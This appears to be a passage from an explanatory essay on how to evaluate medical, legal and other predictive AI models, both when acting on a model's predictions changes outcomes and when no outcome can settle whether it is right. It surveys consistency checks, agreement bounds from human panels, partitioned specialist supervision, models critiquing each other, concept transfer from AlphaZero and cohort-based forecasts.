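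Regulators don't generally insist on trials like these. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had tested only three for effects on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. FDA guidance calls for developers to monitor a device after its release and lets them agree certain updates in advance. The European Medicines Agency also recommends planned monitoring. But according to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023), both kinds of monitoring mostly concern how accurately a model predicts.

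### When a model changes the events it predicts

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show why accuracy is a poor measure once doctors start to act on a model. In their main example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients near the end of life, so it uses a model to find those likely to live longest and treats only them. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people it would have helped.

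Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing tumours. With radiotherapy, 40 of the first group and 70 of the second survive for six months. Without it, only 20 of the first group would survive, but the number in the second would still be 70. If the hospital stops treating the first group, 20 more people die within six months. The difference in survival between the groups grows, so the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75.

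A helpful model can appear to be failing. Suppose a model gives 100 people a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 people a 10% risk, and both forecasts are right. Doctors then give the first group a drug that halves their risk. The drug prevents 15 heart attacks, but the two groups' risks are now closer together, so the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might stop using it.

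Calibration would change in both examples. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, using the model has made no useful difference. Either the doctors treated people as they had before, or they changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. The proof assumes a simple setting in which doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one, but it suggests that a hospital should worry if a model stays perfectly calibrated.

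Retraining on the new records can make matters worse. In the heart attack example, the new records would show a 15% risk for the first group, so a model trained on them would predict 15%. Doctors who stopped the drug because of that prediction would bring the risk back to 30%. This is the same mistake as concluding from the pneumonia records that asthma protects people.

### Changing patients and fading skills

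Populations and record-keeping also change for reasons unrelated to the model, which is known as drift. NYUTron, the hospital-notes model described earlier, was less accurate on cases from after its training period. Regular checks can detect such a drop, but they can't distinguish drift from doctors preventing the predicted events. A hospital should retrain the model if the cause is drift, but retraining may do harm if doctors are preventing the events.

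The practitioners change too. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised and the patients in the two periods may have differed, so it can't prove that the doctors had lost skill. But if they had, the centres would be worse off than before whenever the AI was unavailable.

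Loss of skill would also distort later tests. Suppose doctors find 28% of cases of a disease unaided and 32% with a model, a gain of 4 points. If relying on the model lowers their unaided rate to 22% while their rate with it stays at 32%, a new comparison will show a gain of 10 points, although patients are no better off than at the first test.

### Leaving some cases without the model

A hospital can address several of these problems if it keeps withholding the predictions for a small random share of patients. Like a tax authority's random audits, these cases show what happens when the model doesn't influence the decision. If the predictions are still accurate for these patients but not for others, doctors are probably preventing the predicted events. If they are wrong for both groups, the model has drifted. The hospital can also retrain the model on these cases, so that the model doesn't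 learn from the effects of its own predictions.

For this to work, doctors must not apply what they have learned from the model to cases where its predictions are withheld. A doctor who has seen hundreds of alerts may start to recognise the same signs unaided. It may be better to withhold the predictions from whole wards or groups of doctors, or to alternate periods with and without them, as in a switchback experiment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to have access to the model or not. They warn that comparing patients before and after a model's introduction will mix its effects with those of other changes.

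A hospital that withholds predictions to test a model would be hiding a warning that might save someone's life. Suppose that defibrillators halve the 7% yearly risk of death for people flagged by the ECG model, and that a group of hospitals withholds the predictions for 5% of them. To detect the benefit reliably, the hospitals would need about 8,600 flagged patients, and would withhold the predictions for about 430 of them. Roughly 15 of those 430 would die within the year because nobody acted on the prediction.

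The reply to this objection is strong before a trial, because nobody knows whether acting on the prediction helps. Obermeyer and colleagues note that many promising predictors failed to identify patients who benefit from defibrillators, and they call for a randomised trial of their own model. If defibrillators did not help these patients, the other 8,200 would have had an unnecessary operation. The hospitals should still give everyone their usual care, tell patients about the arrangement, and stop early if one group does clearly better.

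The reply is weaker once a good trial has shown that a model saves lives. Hospitals could then withhold predictions only for patients near the cut-off, where the benefit is least certain, or give everyone the established version and randomize only who gets updates. They can also introduce a model in stages. Critical Care Reviews describes a trial of sepsis alerts (based on fixed rules rather than a trained model) in five Saudi hospitals, where wards started using the alerts at different times. Every ward eventually got them, but after the last one started, no wards without alerts were left for comparison.

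Cases without the model would also give doctors practice at working unaided. A radiologist who reads one scan in 20 without help might keep enough skill to notice when the model is wrong, though one in 20 may be too few.

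## Testing a model when no outcome will settle the matter

A hospital that withholds a model's predictions from some patients still has to wait to see what happens to them. If the model forecasts dementia 30 years ahead, the hospital will probably have replaced the model long before it can check the forecast. A court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released, and no later event can show whether a sentence was fair.

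Researchers can learn something about a model even when no outcome will show whether it is right. They developed most of their methods for this on chess, mathematics or short texts, and have hardly tried them on institutional records. Most of the methods also have trouble detecting mistakes that the model shares with whoever is checking it.

### Answers that contradict each other

Even when nobody knows the correct answers, we may know how they must be related. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If its forecast for the group stage is only 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though we can't tell which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used rules like this to test models on chess, forecasting and legal decisions in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023).

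Leela Chess Zero, the chess program tested most thoroughly, plays far better than any human. It scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so the score should stay the same. In 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, the score changed by more than 0.05, and in 0.09% it changed by more than 0.5.

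The score should also stay about the same after a player makes the move that Leela recommends. In one position from a master-level game, playing the recommended move reduced Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%. A beginner could see that one of the two estimates was badly wrong. Eight times as much searching reduced the number of such failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

Fluri and colleagues asked two OpenAI models to forecast events that had not happened yet. The table shows how often the models seriously broke each rule, meaning by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

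| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of a running total or a record move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both models are long out of date, but an attempt to improve them suggests that training a model to pass one check may not make it more consistent in general. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, it seriously broke the first rule only 2.9% of the time, but it did no better on rewording or on the probability rule in the last row.

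The two legal tests used the data closest to institutional records. One used a model trained on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the model's prediction, but rewording the fact it gave the most weight changed half of its "no violation" predictions to "violation". In the other test, researchers asked GPT-3.5 to decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 real defendants, based on their criminal records and then on altered versions of those records. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

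A model can pass such tests and still be wrong. A model that refused bail to everyone would pass, because it would never treat a defendant with a worse record more favourably. A medical event model can pass some checks automatically, even if its simulations are nonsense. If it uses the same simulated futures to estimate the risk of a heart attack within two years and within five, the five-year risk can't be lower, because every heart attack in the first two years also counts towards the five. A model that has learned a mistake shared by a whole profession will probably repeat it in both versions of a case, so its two answers won't contradict each other.

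The rule may also be wrong. A doctor might insist that adding asthma to a pneumonia patient's record should never lower the predicted risk of death. The pneumonia models described earlier would fail that check, although their forecasts were right for patients who received the usual care. Rules of arithmetic don't have this problem, but a medical rule may be a belief that the records could correct.

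### What agreement among people implies

Consistency checks find mistakes but don't measure accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how to bound accuracy, under certain assumptions, using only the answers of fallible people.

The first step is to limit how accurate the people can be. Suppose that two equally good doctors judge the same cases and each is right with probability a. If one doctor being right makes it no less likely that the other is, both will be right in at least a² of the cases. They agree whenever they are both right, so their rate of agreement is at least a². This means that

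a ≤ √(rate of agreement)

If two panelists agree on 64% of cases, each is right at most 80% of the time. For a larger panel, the calculation uses the average agreement between pairs.

The second step is to find a minimum for the model's accuracy by comparing its answers with the panel's majority answer. Xu and colleagues assume that when the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the majority's mistake. If so, the model is right at least as often as it agrees with the majority. If panel members agree with one another 64% of the time, and the model agrees with their majority 85% of the time, the model is more accurate than the average member.

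The researchers first checked their assumptions on a task with known answers, in which ten people judged which colour or shape was most common in each of 100 pictures. The assumptions held, and the researchers then applied the method to public collections of text. In one, five people had judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers estimated that the average person was right at most 87.9% of the time, while the best model agreed with the combined human answer on 91.9% of 10,000 examples. Allowing for sampling error, they were 99.99% confident that the model was better than the average person. With a similar lead on a set of 1,821 film-review sentences, they were only 62% confident.

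We can't conclude anything about the best person on the panel from these results. The method would also be hard to apply to existing institutional records, which usually contain only one decision per case. A hospital would have to ask several doctors to judge the same charts.

The greater danger is that the model has learned the doctors' shared mistakes. Suppose that 101 doctors answer yes-or-no questions. In 80% of cases each doctor has a 95% chance of being right, but the other 20% involve a misleading symptom, and each doctor has only a 40% chance. The average doctor is right in

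0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%

of cases. Any two doctors agree about 83% of the time, so the method would conclude that the average doctor is right at most 91% of the time.

A model that always gives the majority's answer would agree with the majority in 100% of cases, so the method would certify it as better than the average doctor. But the majority is nearly always wrong about the misleading symptom, so the model would be right only about 80% of the time, slightly less often than the average doctor.

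The second assumption has failed here, but nobody could tell from the doctors' and the model's answers alone. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers to check the assumptions where possible. In medicine these might come from autopsies, but for a question such as whether a criminal sentence was fair, there may be none to collect.

### Specialists who each rule out one answer

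A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses judgments like this to estimate a model's accuracy on questions that no single expert could answer.

Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. Researchers send each question to a randomly chosen specialist, who says only whether the answer they cover is correct. A "no" rules out that answer. The model answers the same questions, and the researchers count how often it gives the answer the specialist ruled out.

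If the specialists are reliable, they never rule out a correct answer. When the model is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong answers, and the specialist has ruled out one of these at random. The two match with probability 1/(K − 1). Let A be the model's accuracy and q the share of these cases in which the specialist ruled out the model's answer. Then

q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), so A = 1 − (K − 1)q

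If there are four possible answers and the specialists rule out the model's answer 5% of the time, the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 5% = 85%.

Ruling out one answer gives less information than naming the right one, so the test needs more cases. To be as precise as a test with full answers, it needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about 3.4 times as many for four options and 85% accuracy, and 71 times as many for 16 options and 20% accuracy.

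Yin and colleagues tested the method on summaries of medical papers, sorted by type of disease, and on Japanese companies' financial reports, sorted by industry. An AI system's estimated accuracy on the medical summaries was 70.4% using full answers and 68.8% using ruled-out answers. For the financial reports, with 16 industries and only 496 reports, the estimates were 19.4% and 10.8%, which shows how imprecise the method becomes with many options and few cases.

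The financial reports are institutional records of a kind, but the specialists were simulated. The researchers generated their replies from the known answers, so they never made mistakes, as real specialists would. Suppose there are 10,000 cases with four possible answers, and in 10% of them the specialist responsible for the right answer would fail to recognise it. Two models could both be 85% accurate even if one got all of those cases right and the other got them all wrong.

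| | Model that is right where specialists fail | Model that is wrong where specialists fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with an answer ruled out | 7,750 | 7,750 |
| Model's answer correctly ruled out | 375 | 375 |
| Model's answer wrongly ruled out | 250 | 0 |
| Estimated accuracy | 76% | 85% |

The method penalises the first model for knowing something that the specialists don't. The second model shares their blind spot and gets full credit.

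To use the method properly, a hospital would have to send specialists a random selection of charts, including many that have nothing to do with their field. If it used opinions already in its records, the formula would make the model look less accurate than it is. Heart specialists, for example, often write that a patient's symptoms have another cause, but they mostly see patients whom another doctor suspected of having heart disease. Heart disease is a plausible wrong answer for these patients, so a model that is wrong will choose it more often than it would by chance.

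### Models that criticise one another

A person who can't follow a 50-page proof may still be able to check a claim that a particular step is wrong. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases a test of mathematical ability on this difference, using eight language models.

One of eight models writes a question and its own answer. The other seven look for an error in the answer or a flaw in the question, and the researchers drop the question if any objection holds up. Otherwise, the seven answer the question, and its author must either accept each answer or point to a specific error in it. The models not involved in the dispute vote on whether the error is real, and if they disagree, a person decides. An answer counts as correct unless someone has shown a specific error in it or an important gap that makes it impossible to check.

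The eight models wrote 352 questions and had 2,464 chances to answer one another's. The human judges, who all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, spent about 90 hours settling disputes. The researchers then rated the models with a formula like those used to rate chess players. If b is a model's strength and d the difficulty of a question, the chance that the model's answer survives is

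1/(1 + e^−(b − d))

When strength equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When strength is one unit higher, it is 73%.

The models ranked in much the same order by rating as by score on three ordinary mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. The order barely changed when the researchers replaced the human judges with a language model, even one as weak as GPT-3.5. This suggests that, at least in mathematics, a judge can settle such disputes without being able to solve the problems.

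An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong. Marro and colleagues looked at pairs of answers to the same question where nobody had proved either answer wrong. In 4.2% of these pairs, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was false. These contradictions were most common when one answer came from GPT-3.5.

If all the critics have learned the same misconception, none of them will point out an error based on it. The human judge won't catch it either, because the judge sees only the errors that a critic has pointed out.

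The researchers did not test the method on institutional records. It might suit some legal and tax questions, since a critic can point out that a ruling misquotes a statute or that a calculation contains an error. It is much less useful for a forecast given without reasoning. If a model puts a patient's risk of dementia within 30 years at 12%, a critic has no step to refute. A critic also has no clear error to point to if one judge would give a sentence of four years and another five.

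### Teaching a model's ideas to experts

If people can learn what a model knows, they may be able to judge that knowledge for themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach concepts from the program AlphaZero to four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. AlphaZero had learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

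When AlphaZero considers a position, its neural network produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a "concept" in these numbers. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had rejected, and searched for a list of weights, v, such that

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step of the line. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Among the lists that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which usually leaves most of the weights at zero. This makes the concept simpler and more likely to represent a single idea.

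They then removed concepts that were unlikely to be useful or new. To test usefulness, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and checked whether it then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test novelty, they checked whether the patterns in AlphaZero's games could reproduce a concept more accurately than the patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

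Each grandmaster attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words. All four grandmasters did better on the new puzzles. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

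In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. Each part of the plan was familiar, but the combination was new to the grandmaster.

The study was small and had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for stranger moves without learning the particular concepts. Each grandmaster also saw different concepts, so the results can't show which were easiest to learn.

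A more basic problem is that a puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. If AlphaZero had been wrong, a grandmaster who learned its mistake would have scored better. This matters little in chess, where AlphaZero's results show that its ideas generally work. In medicine, doctors who learned a false pattern from a model would agree with the model more often, which would look like confirmation. They would need separate evidence that the pattern was real.

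The nearest equivalent using institutional records is the Swedish ECG study, where the slurring that people could see accounted for only a small part of the model's accuracy. Some of what a strong model has learned may be hard to put into human terms. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined another chess model, which plays at grandmaster level, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They could detect familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the model's early layers. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

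### Showing the patients behind a forecast

A doctor can examine the cases that support a model's forecast without understanding how the model works internally. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, proposes that medical models present a group of similar past patients and what happened to them, instead of only a risk score. A kidney specialist could then see which earlier patients with similar illnesses and test results went on to develop kidney failure.

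The proposal has four stages. Before training begins, the first stage is to find unreliable or biased records. The second is to train the model to place similar patients close together. This training includes difficult pairs of patients who look alike but belong in different groups. In the third stage, the model learns to combine different kinds of data, such as scans and laboratory results, without losing these groupings. Finally, doctors inspect the groups and correct them.

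The right comparison group depends on the question. The patients most useful for predicting a 75-year-old's risk of kidney failure may not be the most useful for predicting the same person's risk of heart failure. Zheng argues that existing models tend to use one measure of similarity for every question and don't show doctors which patients they treat as similar.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk because 12 of 40 similar patients developed kidney failure. The doctor can see that the estimate is based on few cases, and that the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 47%. If most of the 12 took a drug the hospital no longer uses, the doctor can also see that the forecast is probably too high.

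A doctor inspecting the group could have found the problem with asthma and pneumonia by seeing how many of the patients with asthma had received intensive care. The doctor could have done this without knowing how the model worked or waiting for new patients to die.

This method is designed for institutional records, but it is still mostly a proposal. Zheng illustrates it with four medical uses and sets out five hypotheses for other researchers to test. One risk is that doctors will change the group to fit what they already believe. If a doctor removed six of the 12 patients with kidney failure because they seemed untypical, the estimated risk would fall from 30% (12 of 40) to 18% (6 of 34). Doctors could guard against this by choosing the group before they see its outcomes.

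Checking the records of similar patients can't reveal what nobody recorded. If doctors everywhere missed the same disease, those patients' records would look healthy to any doctor who reviewed them. For a 30-year dementia forecast, the comparison group could include only people who entered the records at least 30 years ago. Their outcomes are known, but many received treatments that doctors no longer use, and doctors at the time may have recorded dementia much less often.
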